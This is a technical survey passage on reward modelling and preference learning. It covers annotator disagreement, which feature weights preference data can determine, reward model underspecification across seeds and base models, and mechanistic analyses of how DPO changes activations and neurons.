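Many personalized models learn the features from data. Each annotator $i$ has a vector of weights $a_i$, each response $j$ has a vector of features $b_j$, and the score is $a_i \cdot b_j$. Because a few features explain most of the variation in scores, one annotator's choices help estimate another's, so each annotator needs to make fewer comparisons. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study a more general version in which each annotator can have a nonlinear preference function.

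Even perfect knowledge of the scores wouldn't determine the features. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$a_i^\top b_j = (M^\top a_i)^\top (M^{-1} b_j)$$

so one can transform the features and compensate in the weights without changing any choice. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity. One annotator weights them 2 and 1, and another weights them 1 and 2. Now replace the features with their sum and their difference, accuracy minus brevity. The first annotator's weights become 1.5 and 0.5, and the second's become 1.5 and −0.5. In the first description both annotators value both qualities, whereas in the second they want opposite things on one of them.

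Factor analysts, who explain people's test scores by a few underlying traits, call this the rotation problem. They often require the traits to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. Without that requirement, one could also stretch or skew the features without changing the fit. A claim that annotators divide along a learned feature therefore needs support from outside the fit. The developer could specify the features in advance, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, or assume that each annotator cares about only a few of them.

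With enough comparisons from each annotator, the data determine the differences between that annotator's scores. We can then work out how many features are necessary and which annotators tend to agree. Adding a constant to all of an annotator's scores doesn't change the differences, so Fan and colleagues fix the constant by making each annotator's scores average to zero. They estimate the scores and rankings directly, and neither depends on the choice of features.

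### Learning a distribution of scores

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, whatever the kind of hidden context.

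Training on pooled preferences can harm a minority of users. In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms the students who need it. Numerical ratings would avoid this failure if people reported their utilities accurately, because least-squares regression on ratings converges to the mean utility. With comparisons, annotators may also gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

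Distributional preference learning replaces the single score for each response with a distribution of scores. Pooled comparisons contain some information about the width of that distribution. Suppose the distributions are normal and independent, and a response's mean score is 1 above a weak opponent's and 1 below a strong opponent's. If every distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the response beats the weak opponent 76% of the time and the strong one 24%. If the response's standard deviation is 3 and the opponents' are still 1, the rates are 62% and 38%. A response that divides annotators therefore has win rates closer to 50% against both opponents, and comparisons with enough opponents can distinguish it from a middling response that everyone judges alike.

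Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as another kind of hidden context. A response can therefore have a wide distribution because people disagree about it or because it is hard to judge, and the width doesn't show which. A separate distribution for each response also can't show whether the people who like one response also like another.

The method can still flag records that mix incompatible standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response for one part and preferred responses that didn't comply with harmful requests for the other. The model wasn't told which instructions the raters had followed for each record, but it gave uncertain scores where the two standards conflict. Penalizing that uncertainty greatly reduced how often it preferred responses that complied with jailbreaks,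 which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The hidden context was the raters' instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find groups of people with different tastes.

### How much disagreement is more than noise?

The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of annotator disagreement into three kinds: the data, such as an ambiguous text; the task, such as unclear instructions; and the annotators, including their preferences, backgrounds and mistakes. It separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. The sources can interact, for example when people from different groups consistently read an ambiguous sentence in different ways.

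Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for these causes in two datasets with several annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair, from a list of ten in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. The most common causes were:

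| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust server, while the other imitated the server's command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so annotators could disagree without anyone making a mistake. The paper concludes that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation errors.

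This is good evidence that disagreement often has a sensible cause, but weaker evidence that the disagreement is stable. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses and agreed only moderately with one another about them. An annotator who picked the longer answer today might pick the shorter one tomorrow. Asking the same annotators again would test this directly.

Developers often remove evidence of disagreement before training. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and many teams keep only the majority's choice. *Diverging Preferences* trained standard reward models and found that they gave similar score differences to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. Models that predicted a distribution of scores were better at telling the two kinds of pair apart,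 raising the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation) by 0.16.

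## Which features can a preference dataset teach?

A preference dataset can teach a model how much a feature of a response matters only if the responses in some pairs differ on that feature and the feature sometimes varies separately from the others. If the data don't determine a feature's weight, the weight after training depends on the network and the training procedure. Two reward models trained on the same data can therefore agree on comparisons like those in the dataset but disagree on new ones.

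### Only differences within pairs count

Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ lists the features and $w$ their weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are $w \cdot z$, where $z = \phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)$ is the difference between the two responses' features. If some vector $v$ satisfies $v \cdot z = 0$ for every pair in the dataset, then

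$$(w + v) \cdot z = w \cdot z$$

and no number of choices can distinguish the weights $w$ from the weights $w + v$. The data determine only the part of $w$ that lies in the span of the differences, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. The free constant for each prompt is a special case, since a feature of the prompt alone never differs within a pair.

Take three features of medical answers: accuracy, length and politeness. The log-odds are

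$$w_a\,\Delta a + w_l\,\Delta l + w_p\,\Delta p$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers on that feature. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, $\Delta p$ is always zero and $w_p$ can be any number. The physicians who made the choices might value politeness highly or dislike it, and the records would be the same.

Now suppose accuracy and length always differ together by equal amounts, so that $\Delta a = \Delta l$. The log-odds become $(w_a + w_l)\,\Delta a$, and the choices fix only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 2, all the weights in this table fit the data perfectly:

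| Accuracy weight | Length weight | Accurate and long preferred to inaccurate and short | Accurate and short preferred to inaccurate and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The third column describes pairs like those in the dataset, where the three sets of weights agree. The last column describes a kind of pair that the dataset lacks. In general, the data determine the model's prediction for a new pair only if that pair's difference lies in the span of the differences in the dataset.

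Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. If the more accurate response is the shorter one in one pair out of 20, unlimited data would identify the weights on both accuracy and length. But in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, only 500 provide information about $w_a - w_l$, while the other 9,500 provide information about $w_a + w_l$. When choices are close to even, the error in the estimated difference is more than four times the error in the estimated sum.

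*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined five features that can mislead reward models in this way: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs from the Skywork dataset, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other response had none. The paper concludes that reward models often rely too heavily on such features. A feature can have a large weight even if the overall skew toward it is modest. If answers full of jargon are usually less clear, the effects of large positive weights on jargon and clarity would nearly cancel in the training pairs, and the weight on jargon would become obvious only when comparing two equally clear answers.

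### What training does with a free weight

Suppose the features are fixed activations and training adjusts only $w$, the linear layer or "head" that turns them into a score. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, write out the gradient for this case. With a penalty of $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ on large weights, each step moves $w$ in the direction

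$$\text{average of } \big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot z)\big)\, z \;-\; 2\lambda w$$

where $z$ is now the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The first term is a weighted sum of differences within pairs, so it can't change any part of $w$ outside their span. If politeness never differs, only the penalty affects its weight, shrinking it towards zero. Without the penalty, the weight stays at its initial value. A head that starts with random weights will then have a random preference about politeness, which changes with the random seed.

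Every step adds the same amount to the weights for accuracy and length. If both weights start at 0, both end at 1. If they start at 0.5 and −0.5, they end at 1.5 and 0.5. Neither result depends on which feature the annotators cared about.

The split also depends on how strongly the network represents each feature. Training puts more weight on the feature with the larger difference in activations, which may well be length. Suppose the activations change twice as much for length as for accuracy, so that each pair differs by 2 for length and 1 for accuracy. Length then receives twice the gradient, and the weights end at 0.4 for accuracy and 0.8 for length. The log-odds on the original kind of pair are still $0.4 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2$. For an accurate short answer against an inaccurate long one, they are $0.4 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 2 = -1.2$, so the model picks the accurate answer only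 23% of the time.

These results hold for plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so it can move $w$ outside the span of the differences.

Reward-model training normally changes the network underneath the head as well, and then even plain gradient descent offers no such guarantee. Let $g_i$ be the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in pair $i$. One small training step on pair $i$, with step size $\eta$, changes the score difference $g_j$ of another pair by approximately

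$$\eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(g_i)\big)\, \nabla g_i \cdot \nabla g_j$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to all the weights being trained. For a linear head on fixed features, the gradients are just the feature differences. Their product is zero if the responses in pair $i$ are equally polite and those in pair $j$ differ only in politeness. In a deep network, many of the same weights help compute both politeness and accuracy, so the product is usually not zero. Training on accuracy can therefore raise or lower the scores of polite answers even though no annotator ever chose between a polite answer and a rude one. The direction of the change depends on how the network was already organized.

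Training also doesn't ensure that a reward model represents every quality a developer cares about. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) froze existing reward models and trained classifiers on their final activations to detect six qualities. The classifiers told harmful from harmless responses with 90.9% accuracy for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 54.5% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The models differ in size, base model and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the preference pairs alone.

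### Finding the features in a dataset

Developers rarely know in advance which features vary within their pairs. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding them. It distinguishes *measurable preferences*, which concern features that differ between the two responses, from *expressed preferences*, which concern features that predict the annotators' choices. Measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so a developer can examine them before paying for labels.

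The method represents each response as a text embedding, a vector that summarizes its content. It subtracts one response's embedding from the other's and trains a *sparse autoencoder* on the differences. This network learns a list of features and approximates each difference as accurately as it can using only a few of them. Here the list has 32 features, and the network uses about four for a typical pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of that feature.

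GPT-5 then describes each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. To check the description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response in each fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. Finally, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the annotators' choices from each feature, controlling for the difference in length. Without this control, features resembling length tend to appear among the expressed preferences.

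They applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a set of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the choice of responses matters. Both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 language models, and these often differed in tone or in whether they answered at all. Community Alignment took four responses from a single model asked to express diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned social justice or gave practical steps. Annotators can't express a preference between practical steps and advice about mindset if every response offers the same kind of advice.

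The 32 features capture much, but not all, of what a reward model can learn from the choices. Across the paper's five main datasets, they predict choices with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance. A reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averages 0.766. On average, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, ranging from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on LMArena.

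Accuracy is probably part of what the features miss. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. Leaving out accuracy also affects the weights on the other features. If annotators care only about accuracy, and more accurate responses are always longer, a regression that includes length but not accuracy will assign the whole effect to length.

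Preference datasets can conflict in which features they favor. Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature compared. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points on LMArena, while engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points on HH-RLHF. Many developers combine datasets like these. A linear score with one weight for jokes would have to compromise between them, while a deep reward model could use the prompt to distinguish the contexts, if the prompts differ enough.

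Movva and colleagues tested the effect of the LMArena preference. They found the pairs in which one response most clearly refused and the other typically contained unsafe content, reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of them, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of *RewardBench 2* (2025) rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Performance on the other parts stayed within the original model's margin of error. This experiment is stronger evidence than the regression because it changes the labels and measures the result. It shows that the labels on those pairs made the reward model less safe, but not which difference between the responses was responsible, because reversing a label also reverses what the model learns from all the other differences between them.

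Movva and colleagues warn that the features they identify correlate with annotators' choices and may not cause them. For example, in Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. The annotators may have disliked irrelevant advice. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing response talked about renting clothes to protect the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In these pairs, a dislike of sustainability and a dislike of irrelevance predict the same choices, but they predict opposite choices when a user asks how to reduce a household's emissions. Movva and colleagues also note that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the annotators' choices.

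### Two other ways to divide up preferences

Luo and colleagues look for features by applying principal component analysis to the differences between the activations of chosen and rejected responses in 550,000 pairs. This finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. They treat each direction as a separate reward head and call the result a *decomposed reward model*.

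The labels hardly affect these directions. The calculation uses the average of $zz^\top$, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses replaces $z$ with $-z$, which gives the same product:

$$(-z)(-z)^\top = zz^\top$$

The components are therefore the same whichever response won each pair, except for the effect of an initial step that subtracts the average difference. They describe what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. Expressed preferences come in afterwards, when a few new choices determine each component's weight.

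Luo and colleagues tested 100 components on five kinds of preference, including humour, scientific rigour and user-friendliness. They set the weights using five example choices of each kind. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random directions, and trained one ordinary head without adapting it to the examples. The table shows average accuracy on each set of activations.

| Method | Gemma reward model, 2 billion parameters | Llama reward model, 8 billion parameters | Gemma chat model, 9 billion parameters |
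|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4% | 84.4% | 74.6% |
| 100 random directions | 84.8% | 82.3% | 63.0% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% | 79.6% |

With the smaller reward model, the components gain 19 points over a single head and random directions gain 13, so most of the improvement comes from adapting to the examples. The choice of directions also helps, because on the other two models the components do better than the single head while random directions do worse.

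On the smaller reward model, a single component predicted preferences about humour with 96% accuracy. The same component was also among the best for user-friendliness, so its accuracy doesn't show that it represents humour specifically. Luo and colleagues did not inspect each component to determine its meaning. The method also requires the components to be at right angles to each other, so the right angles aren't evidence about how people's values are structured. When accuracy and length always differ together, principal component analysis returns one direction that combines them, and the two can't be separated using those data.

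Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, describe preferences with words instead of vectors. For each of 18,319 pairs from Chatbot Arena, they told GPT-4o which response the user had preferred and asked for the most likely "stylistic" reasons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 distinct labels, then grouped them into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1% of the pairs. Clarity was the most common, at 48% of pairs, followed by thoroughness at 39% and accuracy at 29%.

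These 21 categories cover more than 89% of the 4,469 labels. The paper presents this figure as the share of variation in preferences between individuals that the categories capture, but the analysis doesn't track individual users or measure how much of the variation in people's choices the categories explain.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also showed 50 people pairs of responses, told them which one had won, and asked them to select the likely reasons from a list. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time. This supports the view that the reasons are plausible, but the participants were guessing at someone else's motives and already knew the choice. With both "thoroughness" and "concise" on the list, they could explain a win by either the longer or the shorter response. A stricter test would be to predict the winner from the categories without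 knowing the choice, as Movva and colleagues do with their features.

The categories can still be useful for selecting training data. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained models with DPO on the pairs from one category at a time, and scores for the intended quality improved significantly in nearly 40% of cases. Training on the "concise" pairs shortened responses by 60%. Those pairs evidently differed consistently in length, whatever the users' actual reasons for their preferences.

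All three methods start from the same kind of record but describe it differently:

| Method | What comes from the data | What comes from the method |
|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Differences between the responses, and how well each feature predicts choices | The embedding, the limit of 32 features, the requirement that few be active, and GPT-5's descriptions |
| Luo and colleagues | The directions in which responses vary, and the choices that set their weights | The network that supplies the activations, the right angles, and the limit of 100 components |
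| Vodrahalli and colleagues | The pairs and choices shown to GPT-4o | GPT-4o's vocabulary, the request for stylistic reasons, the grouping, and the 1% cut-off |

The number of features is one choice that the data don't settle. Movva and colleagues call it a "judgment call". On Community Alignment, a list of 32 features yields 24 distinct, well-described ones, while a list of 128 yields 72. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analyses text with 65,536 features learned from a language model's activations. A list this detailed can reveal accidental patterns that broad categories would miss. For example, the Tulu 3 model adds "I hope it is correct" when a mathematics prompt has a certain format, and the features helped trace this habit to the data used in the model's later training.

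A description can be easier to understand without being closer to the annotators' reasons. Movva and colleagues compared their sparse features with 32 principal components of the same embeddings. On average, 19.6 of the sparse features received descriptions that matched other pairs, against 4.9 of the components. This is a good reason to use sparse features for inspecting a dataset. But we can't tell from the choices alone which description is right, because, as with annotator-specific weights, we can replace features with mixtures of them and adjust the weights without changing any prediction.

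### Agreement on familiar pairs and disagreement elsewhere

If preference data leave some weights undetermined, reward models trained on the same pairs should agree on pairs like those but diverge on responses that differ in new ways. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then trained each copy five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models. At the largest size they compared, accuracy on held-out summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

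The models then chose the best of 16 new responses to each prompt. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time. Some choices were probably close, but models with other pretraining seeds also gave the selected responses significantly lower scores. Eisenstein and colleagues call such reward models *underspecified*, meaning that training reliably produces good results on held-out data of the same kind but variable results on new kinds.

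Recent models show the same problem. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, starting from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores differed substantially across the ten models. A free constant for each prompt can't explain this, because adding it to both scores leaves the gap unchanged. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), changing the random seed moved a reward model's overall score on *RewardBench 2* by about 0.011, but moved its score on a part that depends on subtle differences by 0.072. With a fixed seed, the variation on that part fell to 0.008, so most of it came from the random choices made in training.

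The base model can have a more systematic effect. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on Llama and Gemma base models with identical preference data and settings. They used the reward models to score every word or word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama reward models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively high, while the Gemma ones ranked words about love and relationships relatively high. The base models' word probabilities already showed the same difference.

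During training on about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Across datasets of different sizes, roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. The partial convergence suggests that the pairs contain some information about these values, but too little to quickly override what the models started with. Ranking single words is an unusual test, and Christian and colleagues checked the models they trained on only two of many possible value dimensions. But existing reward models based on Llama and Gemma differ in the same way, although they perform similarly on the original RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* also reports that reward models tend to slightly favour text written by their own base model, even among models trained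 on the same preference data.

These differences matter because developers use reward models on text that may not resemble the training pairs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. It also reports that the scores implied by DPO can lose up to 7% in accuracy when a different language model writes the responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a fixed benchmark may be misleading if the language model being trained writes responses unlike those in the benchmark.

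Such disagreement can occur even when new responses resemble the training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured how far generated responses lay from the average training response in a reward model's activations. Language models trained by DPO with a higher $\beta$ wrote responses closer to that average, yet a group of reward models disagreed more about them. The paper attributes this to the low diversity of the responses. Distance from the average also doesn't show whether the training pairs varied in the relevant way. A polite answer and a rude one can both lie close to the average, but if no training pair differed in politeness, the annotators' choices provide no basis for ranking them.

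## What changes inside a model trained on preference pairs?

Preference training tends to make small changes throughout a network. These changes depend on the pretrained network, the loss and the optimizer as well as the pairs. Some experiments have found that training moves activations in nearly the same direction for every prompt, or that most of its effect appears in a few layers. Neither pattern shows that the model has acquired the annotators' preferences.

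### Different activations, same outputs

The DPO loss depends on the model being trained only through the probabilities it gives to the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose one layer computes an activation $h$ and the next multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $h$ with $Mh$ and $W$ with $WM^{-1}$ gives the same result:

$$(WM^{-1})(Mh) = Wh$$

The two networks give every text the same probability, so no preference data can favour one over the other. Yet their activations can be quite different. If $M$ is a rotation, a feature carried by a single neuron in the first network may involve thousands of neurons in the second. If $M$ also stretches the space, perpendicular directions may end up 45 degrees apart. Nonlinear operations between layers rule out some choices of $M$ in a real network, but others, such as reordering the neurons, still leave the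 probabilities unchanged.

A difference probe can do equally well on a network with activations $h$ and one with activations $Mh$, where $M$ is invertible, because weights $w$ on $h$ give the same score as weights $(M^{-1})^\top w$ on $Mh$. But the angle between two directions, the length of an activation and the number of neurons involved can all differ between the two networks.

Training can also produce the same change in output by altering different layers. Suppose the log-odds between two words are $u \cdot h$, with output weights $u = (1, 0)$ and activation $h = (2, 1)$, so the log-odds are 2. Training could raise this to 3 by moving the activation to $(3, 1)$ or by changing the output weights to $(1.4, 0.2)$. These two changes would have different effects on other prompts, but we can't tell them apart from records about this prompt.

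The starting network helps determine which solution training finds. A gradient step that raises $u \cdot h$ by changing the output weights adds a multiple of $h$ to $u$. If we take the same step in the network transformed by $M$ and translate the result back into the original coordinates, the change is

$$u \to u + \eta\, M^\top M h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This equals the original step, $u + \eta h$, for every $h$ only if $M$ is a rotation or reflection. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore give different outputs after one training step on the same pair. This is why doubling the activation for length changed the trained score in the earlier example of medical answers.

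In practice, pretraining sets this starting point, which fits the finding that reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different values after identical training. The optimizer also affects what the network learns. Adam treats each coordinate separately, so even rotating the activations can change the result.

### Is the change a single added vector?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO has nearly the same effect as adding one vector to a model's activations. Their argument starts at the last layer, where each token $y$ has an output embedding $e_y$ and a probability proportional to $e^{h \cdot e_y}$. If the chosen response continues with token $w$ and the rejected one with token $l$, the total that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels:

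$$\log \pi(w \mid x) - \log \pi(l \mid x) = h \cdot (e_w - e_l)$$

DPO increases this difference, so its gradient pushes $h$ in the direction $e_w - e_l$.

To test the idea, Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets, keeping the token embeddings fixed. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the final-layer activation before training from the one after. They averaged these shifts to get a vector $v^\star$. Most individual shifts had a cosine similarity with $v^\star$ between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

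They also computed the singular values of the shifts, which measure the size of the shifts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The second-largest value was typically less than a tenth of the largest. By this measure, the change was close to *rank one*, where every shift is a multiple of the same vector.

A cosine of 0.94 means that 88% of a shift's squared length lies along $v^\star$. If the shifts have similar lengths, the singular values imply that the other 12% is spread over more than a dozen directions. This small remainder may contain much of what training changed for particular prompts.

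The derivation does not explain why the shifts are so similar. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out that the derivation gives no common direction when the pair of tokens varies. If "Yes" beats "No" in one record and "No" beats "Yes" in another, the two vectors $e_w - e_l$ are opposites and average to zero. The formula is also exact only for a single next token after the same preceding text. For whole responses, it applies at the point where they first diverge. After that, the model's activations differ because it is continuing two different texts.

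*D-STEER* calls both $e_w - e_l$ and the measured average $v^\star$ a "steering vector" and equates them in its conclusion, but its derivation doesn't show that they are equal. The common direction is an empirical result that needs another explanation. It may arise because chosen responses tend to begin in similar ways, so training makes the same opening words more likely after every prompt. Repeating the experiment with shuffled labels would show how much of the shift comes from the preferences rather than from further training of any kind.

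The meaning of the result also depends on the layer. At the last layer, a common shift is mainly a fact about the model's outputs. The output embeddings stayed fixed, so no transformation $M$ is available there, and the next-token probabilities normally determine the activation that multiplies those embeddings because Llama-2 has far more tokens than activation dimensions. Adding a vector $v$ to that activation adds the same amount, $v \cdot e_y$, to the logit of token $y$ (its unnormalized log-probability) whatever the prompt. This could make a model more polite in general, but it couldn't make the model favour "Paris" after one question and "Lima" after another.

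Raina and colleagues also report that one direction dominates the shifts in layers 22 to 30. A fixed vector can do more at an earlier layer, because more layers remain to combine it with information about the prompt.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained four models with DPO to write less toxic text. To test how much a single vector can achieve, they also subtracted one toxicity direction, found with a linear probe, from the final-layer activations of the original models. This achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

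A single vector did less well on general preferences. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. They took the average difference between the activations of chosen and rejected responses and added it at every token in one middle layer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The best version of this vector lowered the SimPO loss from 6.99 to 5.39, about a third of the improvement from ordinary SimPO training, which lowered it to 2.19. They did not optimize the vector directly for the loss, so a better one may exist. An adapter that varied the added vector with the input lowered the loss to 2.58.

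These results suggest that one direction can account for much of the effect of training against a narrow fault such as toxicity, but less of the effect of training on varied preferences.

### Low rank does not mean shallow

Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe". The rank of a change can't settle that question. Suppose a network already has a direction $a$ along which harmful requests score high and harmless ones score zero, and that training adds

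$$\Delta h = (a \cdot h)\, v$$

where $v$ makes a refusal more likely. Every shift is a multiple of $v$, so the change has rank one. But its size depends on the network's own representation of harm, and the model will refuse new kinds of harmful request if $a$ recognizes them. It would be reasonable to say that this model has learned to avoid helping with harm, using knowledge it already had.

Conversely, a model that memorized unrelated answers to a thousand prompts could shift in hundreds of directions without having learned any general value. *D-STEER* allows the size of the shift to vary between prompts, so its results are compatible with the refusal example. How that size varies would be more informative than the number of directions. If the size still depends on the meaning of a request after someone rewords the request, the model has learned more than a response to certain words.

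Raina and colleagues nearly restored the original behaviour by subtracting $v^\star$, but a change that is easy to reverse can still depend on a detailed representation of the prompt.

### Is the effect in a few layers?

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one model into another to see how the output changes. The experiment compared the base version of Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Chaudhury ran both models on the same text, replaced the base model's activations at one layer with those of the tuned model, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The outcome was the change in

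$$\log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)$$

Patching increased this difference most in the middle layers and had little effect in early and late ones. Patching in random activations or the base model's own activations had almost no effect. At layer 9, keeping only the four main components of the tuned activations gave an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations.

Chaudhury also used LASSO regression to predict the size of the effect on each pair from the distance between the two models' activations at each of the 16 layers. LASSO sets the coefficients of less useful predictors to zero, and only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient (−0.18). Chaudhury treats this as further evidence that preferences reside in a middle layer. However, the negative sign means that pairs with larger changes at layer 8 tended to have smaller effects. LASSO also tends to keep only one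 of several correlated predictors, and distances at neighbouring layers are probably correlated, so a zero coefficient doesn't show that a layer is irrelevant.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The two versions therefore differ in how they handle instructions and conversations, as well as in anything they learned about preferences.

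Layer 8's activations include the effects of all earlier layers, so patching them transfers everything that has changed up to that point. A peak there therefore doesn't mean that training mainly changed that layer. If the patch covers every token, patching the last layer should almost reproduce the tuned model's own output. The small effect at the last layer would then mean that the tuned model favoured the chosen responses barely more than the base model did. In that case, the larger effect in the middle would come from combining parts of two networks.

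### Is the effect in a few neurons?

Research on toxicity has examined individual neurons. An MLP layer, one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model, produces a sum

$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

in which each neuron $i$ has a fixed *value vector* $v_i$ and a strength $m_i$ that depends on the text. Andrew Lee and colleagues had proposed that DPO reduces toxicity by weakening a few neurons whose value vectors promote toxic words. In 2024, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributed only 31.8% of the reduction to such neurons, measured along a toxicity direction in the activations. The rest came from other neurons, including some that pushed the output away from toxicity.

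Yang and colleagues measured the effect on generated text instead. They selected the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity direction, set their strengths to their average values after DPO, and left the rest of the original model unchanged. The table gives average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text.

| Version of the model | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
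|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All toxicity-reducing neurons patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. The value vectors barely changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the vectors before and after training. Small weight changes throughout the network changed how strongly nearly all the neurons activate. After training, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction, and the rest contributed more.

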